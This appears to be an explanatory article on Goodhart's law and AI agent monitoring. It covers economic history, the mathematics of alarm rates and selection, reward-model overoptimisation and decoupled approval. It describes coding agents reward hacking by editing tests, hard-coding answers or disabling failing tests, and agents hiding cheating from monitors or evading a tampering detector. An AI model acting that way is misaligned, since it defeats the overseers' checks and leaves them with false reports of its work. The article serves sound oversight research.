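# Goodhart's law and the monitoring of AI agents: keeping a diagnostic from becoming a reward

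## Measures, rewards and monitors

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people use the number as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about money-supply statistics in 1975, and others have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and artificial intelligence. Companies now give long tasks to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run programs and browse the web with little supervision. They use other programs to monitor the agents for misconduct. If the monitors' reports also influence the agents' training, the reports can show less misconduct while the agents behave as badly as before.

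A *measure*, or proxy, is a number that stands for something nobody can observe directly. An exam mark stands for what a pupil knows, and a count of passed tests for whether a program works. A measure becomes a *target* when somebody tries to raise or lower it, or picks people or machines by their scores on it. The number may be the same in both roles, but people and machines have a reason to behave differently once it is a target.

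### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists were arguing over whether the amount of money people hold follows incomes and interest rates closely enough to guide a central bank. The Bank assigned Goodhart to find out. Goodhart recalls in the memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relationship looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure. In 1971, partly because of these results, it dropped direct limits on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead.

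Within a couple of years the £M3 relationship had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the reform itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. The relationship for M1 held. Most developed countries had similar trouble, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart made this point in a joking footnote, writing that a regularity that economists have observed in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the memoir's retelling, "will tend to collapse" becomes "will collapse".

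Britain later made £M3 an official target, despite the Bank's warning that the relationship was too unreliable to support one. By then, banks had avoided a limit on deposit growth, known as the corset, by moving business to places that the £M3 figure did not cover. When the corset ended in mid-1980, the Bank expected £M3 to rise by a little over 2% in a month, but it rose by nearly 5%.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, probably had the idea before Goodhart, in versions going back to 1969. Campbell's law, in its best-known form from the mid-1970s, holds that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell gave the example of a school programme in Texarkana that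 paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell also observed that people in Chicago distrusted the vote count despite elaborate precautions, but mostly believed the census, which had hardly any. Campbell's explanation was that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while for a long time almost nothing had depended on the census. Campbell conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

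The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a historian of accountability, and applied it to degree results. Once universities expect every student to get an upper second, the grade does little to distinguish the better students.

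These statements differ in what goes wrong, though they are often treated as one law. Goodhart's remark is about a statistical relationship and requires no dishonesty, since the banks that competed for deposits were doing what the reform encouraged. Campbell's law is about people under pressure, and it adds a second kind of damage: the Texarkana pupils got worse teaching as well as uninformative scores. It also allows for degrees, since more use of a measure brings more pressure. Strathern's sentence covers any measure, allows no degrees and gives no mechanism. A short personal essay, *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, draws a similar distinction, with Goodhart describing the value of a measure and Campbell the pressure it creates. It also quotes the view that people who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018)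 lists at least four mechanisms by which heavy use of a metric can backfire.

### How a score shapes an AI agent

After a language model learns to predict text, developers commonly train it further by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, usually several times, and a grader, which may be a person or a program, gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many thousands of attempts, these small adjustments add up to large changes in behaviour. The procedure uses only the score, so a mistaken high score reinforces behaviour just as a correct one does.

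For coding agents, the grader is often a set of tests. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes how such agents work in a loop, writing code, running tests on it and revising it based on the results. An agent under pressure to pass can also rewrite the tests, or hard-code the expected answers so that the program prints them without computing anything. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds less obvious methods, such as retrieving the human programmer's original fix from the project's history. The final code may then be correct, but passing the tests doesn't show how the agent obtained it.

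*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four small open models on 1,461 difficult programming-contest problems, using two evaluators. The reward came from a "leaky" evaluator, which a cheating program can satisfy, plus a bonus for laying out the reasoning in the right format. A strict evaluator also examined submissions, but the researchers used its verdicts only to audit what the models had learned, never as part of the reward.

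Counting cheats takes judgement, even with a stricter grader. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies reward hacking in a small arithmetic testbed and in coding tasks, points out that a program can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an honest mistake rather than cheating.

### Monitors and diagnostics

A *monitor* is a person, program or model that examines agents' work, reasoning or internal states and reports on them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is now often another AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier agent watching another as typical, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI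 monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main form of oversight for agents that developers run internally.

Monitors differ in what they read. According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a language model serving as monitor may review an agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts), or both. An agent about to edit a test file may write in its chain of thought that it is going to do so, and why. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to this text outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The joint position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring while warning that it misses some misbehaviour and may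 be fragile. *HACKTRACE* instead reads the internal states that the coding agent computes while it generates its response.

A monitor is a *diagnostic* if its reports do not affect how the monitored agents are trained, selected or rewarded. This depends only on how the reports are used, not on what the monitor reads or how good it is. The strict evaluator in the programming-contest experiment was a diagnostic, but if the researchers had added its verdicts to the reward, the same program would have become part of the target.

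### A software team and its alarm rate

Suppose a company uses a team of coding agents to maintain a large piece of software. Another agent, the *orchestrator*, splits the work into tasks and assigns them. The company continues to train the coding agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding each submission that passes its tests. A monitor reads every passing submission together with the agent's chain of thought and raises an alarm if it detects cheating. The alarms go to a human manager, who cannot read ten thousand submissions a month and so watches the alarm rate. For now, the alarms do not affect the training.

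To measure how often an agent cheats, the manager first has to decide what counts as cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test file as cheating, whether or not it helped, but does not count reading the file. That study used two detection channels that drew on different evidence and could disagree. *HACKTRACE* likewise argues that a monitor should learn to recognise attempted shortcuts, successful or not. The manager also has to choose a denominator. *Countdown-Code* counts cheats only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass any would otherwise have a hacking rate of zero and look honest. The software team follows both conventions by measuring the share of passing submissions in which the agent took a prohibited shortcut.

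Three quantities then determine how often the alarm goes off. The misconduct rate *p* is the share of submissions in which the agent cheated. The monitor's sensitivity *s* is the share of those cheats that it flags, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the share of honest submissions that it flags by mistake. Flagged cheats make up a fraction *ps* of all submissions and flagged honest work a fraction (1 − *p*)*f*, so the alarm rate is

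A = ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose agents cheat in 10% of submissions, and the monitor flags 90% of cheats and 2% of honest work. The alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 10.8%. Some months later it has dropped to 3.76%. The manager would like to conclude that the agents have reformed, and they may have: if misconduct has fallen to 2% and the monitor is as good as ever, the formula gives exactly 3.76%. It gives the same figure if the agents cheat as much as before and the monitor's sensitivity has fallen to 19.6%. In a month with 10,000 submissions, the possibilities look like this:

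| | At the start | Misconduct falls | Sensitivity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate *p* | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity *s* | 90% | 90% | 19.6% |
| Cheats flagged | 900 | 180 | 196 |
| Honest submissions flagged | 180 | 196 | 180 |
| Total alarms | 1,080 | 376 | 376 |
| Cheats missed | 100 | 20 | 804 |

Investigating the alarms does not help the manager much in deciding whether misconduct or sensitivity has fallen. The share of flagged submissions that involve real cheating is 48% in the first case and 52% in the second. With 376 cases, some of them hard to judge, few managers would rely on that difference.

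Other explanations are also possible. The formula can be rearranged as A − f = p(s − f), so if *f* stays at 2%, the alarm rate is 3.76% whenever p(s − 0.02) = 0.0176. This holds for a misconduct rate of 22% and a sensitivity of 10%, in which case cheating would have more than doubled while the alarm rate fell by about two thirds.

Epidemiologists know this problem well, because a medical test also misses some cases and flags some healthy people. They usually quote specificity, which is 1 − *f*, in place of the false-alarm rate. Solving the equation for the true rate gives

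p = (A − f) / (s − f),

which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review under the name of the two researchers who published it in 1978. In their worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors brought the estimated prevalence down to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty arose because the estimate of specificity rested on only 32 people without HIV. If *s* equals *f*, the denominator is zero and the test carries no information about prevalence at all.

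The correction needs values of *s* and *f* that still hold for the population under study. With the old figures of 90% and 2%, the formula returns a misconduct rate of 2% whether the agents have reformed or the monitor has stopped catching them. That rate is correct in the first case and too low by a factor of five in the second. New values are hard to get. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines sensitivity over samples known with certainty to be positive, and the manager has no such set of confirmed cheats.

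The alarm rate is the same whether 20 or 804 of the 9,624 submissions that raised no alarm are cheats. To find out which, the manager would have to sample those submissions or plant known cheats. If the company rewarded its agents for keeping the alarm rate low, they would earn the same reward for hiding their cheating as for giving it up.

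## Why a measure fails once it is optimised

A measure can fail even when no agent is hiding anything or trying to deceive anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and who keeps whatever scores above some threshold on that proxy. The software company is in this position whenever it uses its monitor to choose between submissions or between versions of an agent.

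### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A score is partly merit and partly luck, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. Tall people are better at the game on average, but a team of the tallest will play worse than you would expect from its height.

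Suppose the software company lets its agent attempt each task ten times and submits an attempt that the monitor has not flagged, if there is one. On 10% of tasks the agent finds no honest solution and cheats in all ten attempts. The monitor has a 90% chance of flagging each cheat, independently of the others, so the chance that it flags all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The monitor's effective sensitivity therefore drops from 90% to 35%, and false alarms practically disappear. The alarm rate falls from 10.8% to 3.5%, although the company receives as many cheats as before and has not retrained the agent or changed the monitor. With fifty attempts per task, the alarm rate would be 0.05%.

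*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The regulator may have learned a simplified relationship that was good enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may be different at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limits. Short edits were usually honest in the submissions the company used to build its monitor, so the monitor gives them a low suspicion score. Selecting for the lowest score then picks out one-line edits, and a one-line edit that passes a difficult test probably contains a hard-coded answer.

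*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain, even though people carry umbrellas when it rains. Suppose agents that comment their code carefully rarely cheat, and the monitor flags well-commented code less often. If the manager orders every agent to write comments, the alarm rate will fall but the cheating will continue.

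*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with a goal of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the software team, an agent that has learned the monitor checks for edits to the test file could instead change a configuration setting so that the failing test never runs.

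Only the adversarial mechanism requires an agent that knows about the measure. Noise and extreme values cause problems as soon as somebody selects on the score, and the causal mechanism requires only a manager who acts on it. Keeping the monitor secret from the agents therefore does nothing about these three mechanisms, and it may not fully prevent the adversarial one either. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so it can produce an agent that avoids the test file without knowing that a monitor exists. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about search in general, that a large and rich enough space of possibilities is bound to contain some that act like adversaries.

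The same survey suggests that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a small pilot will mostly reveal the milder problems.

### Selecting on a noisy score

The regressional case has simple mathematics. Write

M = V + E,

where M is the measure, V the true value and E the error. Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero and the same variance. If a submission scores m, how good is it? Nothing distinguishes V from E in this setup, so on average each accounts for half of the total, and the expected true value is m/2. If the variances differ, the expected true value is

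m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

With a standard deviation of 1 for both V and E, increasingly strict selection gives these results:

| Submissions selected | Average score M | Average true value V | Correlation of M and V within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The average score is always twice the average true value, so anyone who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the true value. Selection still helps, because the average true value keeps rising. Someone who knows the two variances can correct the overestimate by halving every score, but this does not improve the choice, because the ranking stays the same.

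*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional variant seems to be just the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, and not what Goodhart's law is about. The objection is fair if the only aim is to pick good submissions, but it applies less well to the last column of the table, which matters a good deal for monitoring.

### Overstating value and failing to discriminate

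A score can fail by overstating the true value or by no longer distinguishing good cases from bad ones. The table shows both failures. Within the top 1%, the scores are close together but the luck behind them still varies a lot, so a difference between two scores is weak evidence of which submission is better. Strathern's point about upper seconds concerned this second failure. Recalibration can correct overstatement, but it can't restore the ability to distinguish good cases from bad ones, because rescaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

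A trainer who only wants better submissions can tolerate both failures as long as the true value keeps rising, but a monitor's purpose is to separate misconduct from proper conduct. Suppose the earlier agent with ten attempts now cheats at random in 10% of its attempts at every task. If the company submits an unflagged attempt whenever there is one, only 1.1% of submissions will be cheats instead of 10%. The alarm rate among submissions will be practically zero, because an unflagged attempt is almost always available. If the agent later began to cheat in half of its attempts, about 9% of submissions would be cheats, yet the alarm rate would still be below 0.1%. Selection therefore improves the submissions but makes their alarm rate useless as a guide to how many are cheats. The manager could still learn from the flag rate across all attempts before selection, which would have risen from 10.8%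 to 46%.

### When errors have heavy tails

So far the true value has never fallen as selection became stricter, because the errors were normally distributed and very large ones were therefore extremely rare. Suppose instead that the test score equals quality, which again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except in one submission in a thousand, where a flaw in the tests adds between 10 and 20 points regardless of quality. The correlation between score and quality is 0.90 over all submissions, which most people would call excellent. The top 10% by score have an average quality of 1.74, and the top 1% have an average of 2.43. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of submissions that benefited from the flaw, and their average quality is 0, the same as a random sample's.

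Mathematicians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are the standard example, and normal distributions are light-tailed. The error in the flawed tests has an upper limit, so it is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect over this range. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculated how the correlation between the measure and the goal changes among the top scorers as selection becomes ever stricter, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

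Their explanation is based on how far submissions overshoot a high threshold. A poor submission needs a larger error to pass it than a good one. If errors follow a power law, the larger the error a submission needs, the further it overshoots on average. The worst submissions in the top group therefore tend to have the highest scores, and the correlation between score and quality becomes negative. If errors are exponential, the expected overshoot is the same for all submissions, and the correlation is zero. If errors are normal, poor submissions overshoot by less, so the correlation stays positive but shrinks towards zero.

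A high overall correlation between a measure and the goal gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, in unfavourable cases, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive when used to select fewer than about half of the candidates, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated a recommender system whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The measure was accurate except that it underestimated how quickly tastes shift, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm that ranked best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest score any candidate achieved on the goal was 56,539. They present this as an illustration, since the model is very simple.

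Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes by what happens as selection becomes extreme:

- There is *no* Goodhart effect if the measure stays correlated with the goal and the goal approaches its maximum.
- The effect is *benign* if the correlation goes to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- It is *weak* if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
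- It is *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum.

With these definitions, the results for independent errors are as follows:

| True value | Error | Average true value as selection tightens | Correlation among top scorers | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Falls slowly to 0 | Benign |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Levels off below 1 | Exactly 0 past a threshold | Weak |
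| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates | Negative, then back to 0 | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising | Approaches 1 | None |

The 2024 paper instead calls a Goodhart effect strong when the correlation becomes negative, so the effect for a uniform value with power-law error is strong by that definition but weak by the later one.

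The assumption that error is independent of value is often false, since a monitor may well make its largest errors on the worst submissions. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption in two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal and the value has the larger variance. The effect is then benign whatever the covariance, and the average true value above a high threshold m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. In the second, the value is exponentially distributed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the value is small. The average value then falls to zero, its minimum, which is the strong form. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the result depends on more than the weight of the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse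 example, in which selection drives the goal towards minus infinity even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

### Overoptimising a reward model

The best-known measurements of the effect in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a second model for high scores from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested how far this can go before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the "gold" reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised against the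 proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used a distance d, the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gold reward R followed

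R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α reflects the initial gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. They chose its formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold reward would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised answers became unlike anything in the proxy's training data. They didn't expect adversarial effects from the GPT-3 models they used, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of such effects. Because the gold reward is itself a model's score, their setup also leaves out one source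 of error, the gap between the answers human raters pick and the answers people really want.

Overoptimisation also occurs in other setups. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar deterioration in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and in methods that only select among finished answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment to test how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number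 of comparisons. According to their theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, squaring the number of comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The theory also implies that the amount of data limits how much optimisation is worthwhile, and that optimising beyond this limit risks making the answers worse. They selected and reweighted existing answers without training a model on the proxy, so their result for data has yet to be tested under reinforcement learning.

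### When optimising a proxy is harmless

These results also show that Goodhart's law does not hold for every measure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, stronger optimisation can raise the average true value without limit. Heavy-tailed errors are also harmless if the true value has an even heavier tail. A trainer who uses a reasonably accurate score to pick the best of a few candidates will usually increase the true value.

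Developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the KL divergence. This safeguard can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues showed that a model can answer as before almost all the time but, very rarely, give an answer whose reward is far too high. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty is close to zero and the true value is no better than before.

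Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are most likely not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They also note that the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails.

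Optimising a measure can fail when its error depends on the true value, even if the error averages zero at every level of true value and is never heavy-tailed. In one example, only mediocre candidates have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre candidates with lucky errors, and the true value stops improving. A code monitor would have this problem if it judged excellent and terrible submissions reliably but was erratic on those in between.

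Limiting the optimisation gives some protection without requiring independence. *Embedded Agency* describes *quantilisation*, choosing at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options instead of taking the best one. If the average error over the trusted set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. For example, if the average error is 0.1 points, the measure overstates the value of an option chosen from the top 10% by at most 1 point on average. It is hard to find a trusted set and to know its average error.

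These conditions all protect the true value, but they generally don't protect the measure's ability to discriminate, which declines even in the benign case. A company may therefore have good reason to optimise a proxy and still be unable to use it as a monitor.

### An argument against proxies

The philosopher Sven Neth goes further in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), arguing that under plausible conditions, maximising any fixed proxy will eventually do harm. The argument does not depend on noise, heavy tails or dishonest agents. It builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has many features that matter, resources are limited, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, one could reduce it, use the freed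 resources to improve a feature that the proxy includes, and get a higher score. Economists have a similar model of employees who neglect tasks that don't affect their pay.

In Neth's numerical example, the value of a situation is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources allow any combination where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total value from 6 to 4.25 for people who started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for people who started with 2 of each.

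The second starting point shows that neglecting the omitted features need not make things worse than before. Neth therefore adds a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when at least one omitted feature is now above its minimum and reducing it to the minimum would leave things worse than today, whatever else improved. This is plausible for the software team if the company counts only passed tests, because code that passes every test but that no human can understand or repair is probably worse than what the company has now. Neth concludes that decision-makers face a dilemma, because they cannot write down what they truly value and the proxies they can write down will fail.

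The best reply is that the theorem is correct but nobody has to optimise to the limit. The theorem describes the end point and does not show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that every feature uses up resources, so it does not apply where an omitted feature needs no resources or comes with the measured ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the reply with a formal result it calls Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But a suitable proxy with much less information can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited.

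Neth considers a practical version of this reply, which is to optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, not measuring it precisely. Neth finds the strategy plausible but points out that even the direction can be hard to know, since the harm may be delayed or have other causes. The proxy's score keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall, so people need evidence from something they are not optimising to know when to stop.

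## What separates a diagnostic from a reward

A monitor can provide such evidence only if nobody is optimising it. Leaving its score out of the reward is not enough, because the software company could ignore alarms in training and still keep whichever version of the agent set off the fewest. A monitor is non-optimised, and so a diagnostic, if its output does not affect, directly or indirectly, the agent's training signal, the criteria anyone uses to select the agent, or anything the agent is trying to obtain.

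The last condition depends on the agent as well as on the training system. An agent that has the goal of staying in use has a reason to avoid triggering alarms that could lead the manager to withdraw it, even if the alarms never affect its reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to work out which variables an agent has reason to influence. A diagram has a node for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility (the quantity it maximises) and one for each other relevant variable. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before deciding.

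Their main example is a recommender system that chooses posts for a user. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn. Because clicks are the system's utility, it may gain by showing polarising posts that make the user more predictable. The system then has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions. To define this for any variable X, write X_d for the value X would take if the agent made decision d. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy,

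E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some d. In words, expected utility would change if X behaved as though the agent had decided d, while the agent's actual decision still determined everything else.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on from X to utility. The path only makes an incentive possible, and its strength depends on quantities that the diagram leaves out. They also show how to redesign the recommender so that its reward is the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect its reward.

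For the software team, the diagram starts with a submission, which includes the agent's chain of thought. One arrow runs from the submission to the test result, and another from the test result to the reward. A third runs from the submission to the alarm, because a monitor is useful only if the agent's conduct affects it. If the alarm leads only to the manager's chart, it is not on a path to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control it. Deducting a point for each alarm would add an arrow from the alarm to the reward. The agent would then have an incentive to prevent alarms, either by behaving honestly or by concealing misconduct.

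The arrow from alarm to reward also matters if the agent can tell when the monitor is on. Everitt and colleagues define a *response incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a given variable. This requires the variable to carry information that helps the agent increase its utility. If alarms don't affect reward, knowing that the monitor is on doesn't help, so an optimal agent can ignore it. If alarms reduce reward, the best policy may be to cheat only when the monitor is off. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would then be a misleading guide to how the agent usually behaves.

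Side effects can occur even without an incentive. If the company also rewards short answers, agents may write down less of their reasoning, and the monitor may miss more cheats even though nobody has rewarded evasion. The method also requires people to know the causal structure, and they can easily omit an arrow that runs through a person, such as a developer who glances at the alarm chart before deciding what to change.

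### Five paths from the alarm to the agent

The definition rules out at least five routes, and only one of them requires the agent to know that a monitor exists:

| Path | Example in the software team | Must the agent know of the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | Training deducts a point for each flagged submission | No |
| Choice among checkpoints or models | The company releases the trained version with the lowest alarm rate | No |
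| Choice among agents at run time | The orchestrator gives more work to agents with few alarms | No |
| Developers who revise training | Developers change the training tasks until the alarm rate falls | No |
| The agent's own knowledge | An agent expects the manager to withdraw it after an alarm, and hides its cheating | Yes, or it must at least suspect one |

Gradient updates, the small adjustments training makes to the model, exert the most detailed pressure because each flagged submission can change the agent. Choosing among checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, acts on whole versions and can favour one that hides its cheating, even if no update used the alarm. At run time the orchestrator changes no parameters, but agents with few alarms end up doing more of the work, so the team's behaviour still changes.

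A diagnostic can also become a reward through developers' own decisions. This route is the hardest to close, because developers read the alarms in order to act on them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on which motives training is likely to produce, describes this as a form of selection in its own right. Developers look at evaluations kept out of training, decide whether to release the model, and change the training if they dislike the results. If they keep only the changes that lower the alarm rate, they are optimising that rate by hand.

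Taken literally, the definition would forbid the manager to act on the monitor in any way that affects the agents, but some uses put much less pressure on the monitor than others. If an alarm leads the company to find and repair a flawed test, and other evidence shows whether the repair worked, the alarm has affected the training once. If the company instead retrains the agents until the alarms stop, every accidental improvement in concealment has a chance to survive. The next section examines how large this difference is.

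Only the last path requires the agent to know about the monitor, but that knowledge can strengthen the others. An agent that knows which evidence the monitor uses can search for ways around it instead of having to find them by chance.

### Decoupled approval

Several proposed training methods remove particular paths. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that can interfere with its own feedback in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. If an action corrupts its own score, ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the corruption.

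Their method uses *approval*, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. It asks the supervisor about the other.
4. Training makes the action it asked about more or less likely, according to the score that comes back.

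Suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 point and tampering 0, and that carrying out tampering adds 10 points to whatever score the agent receives on that step. In ordinary training, honest work scores 1 point and tampering scores 10. With decoupling, if the agent tampers half the time, this adds an average of 5 points to every answer. Questions about honest work then average 6 points and questions about tampering average 5, so honest work keeps its one-point lead.

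The proof generalises this example. Write k for the action in the question, δ(k) for the true approval and c for the corruption. The average policy-gradient update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)],

where π(k) is the probability that the policy chooses k and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The corruption term separates in this way because the agent drew the two actions independently. Its last factor is always zero, since raising the probability of some actions must lower that of others. On average, therefore, the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

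Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The positions of two blocks recorded the agents' feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing them. Standard reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. With a policy-gradient algorithm, approval without decoupling reduced this to 18%, and decoupled approval reduced it to 6%. An agent trained on secure feedback, which gained nothing from moving the blocks, also disturbed them in 6% of episodes. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering only from 26% to 12%.

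In the same experiment, the researchers made a tampering detector part of the reward, using it to penalise an agent and end its episodes early. The detector had caught every episode in which a separate agent, trained with standard reinforcement learning, tampered. The penalised agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector's cut-off. Uesato and colleagues point out that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to release a system. They also warn that if an agent first tampers visibly and later learns to evade the detector, developers may believe they have solved the problem.

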